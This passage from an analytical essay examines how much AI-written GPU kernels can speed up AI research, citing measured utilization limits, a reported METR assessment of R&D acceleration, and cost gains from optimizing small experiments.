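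Throughput gains run out sooner, however. In one case, a profile of the newest attention kernel on Blackwell showed at most 3.7% left to gain. Agarwal and colleagues tried 12 ways of dividing up the work for each of nine generated kernels, and the whole set became only 1.2% faster. When they asked a model to improve 11 kernels that already worked, two rounds produced no speedup. More capable models will do better, but the bound on utilization still applies. A large run at 40% utilization might realistically gain at most about 1.4× on fixed chips, which would speed up research by only 1.18× with λ = 0.5. A large AI workforce could probably achieve most of that gain within months, since it can test kernels in parallel.

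Evidence on AI research as a whole doesn't yet show returns falling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data about training and staff productivity. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3× to 3×), and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how much of the acceleration came from throughput gains. Kernel gains could also level off without being visible in a measure of overall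 progress if learning methods, data and compute kept improving.

New hardware and new model designs would create new throughput gains to find. FlashAttention took more than a year to reach high utilization on some new chips. If AI could do the same work in days, a developer could use its chips fully almost as soon as they were delivered. Researchers could also test unusual architectures more fairly, since these often look slow only because nobody has written good kernels for them.

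The largest unused gains may be in ordinary research code. Optimizing a frontier run is worth an expert's time, but optimizing an experiment that costs a few hundred dollars seldom is. According to the summary of METR's 2025 study, AI agents already beat human engineers on cost in such small jobs, worth under about $500. Faster experiments would speed up the search for learning-efficiency gains, where compute is scarcest, even if the frontier run hardly got faster.
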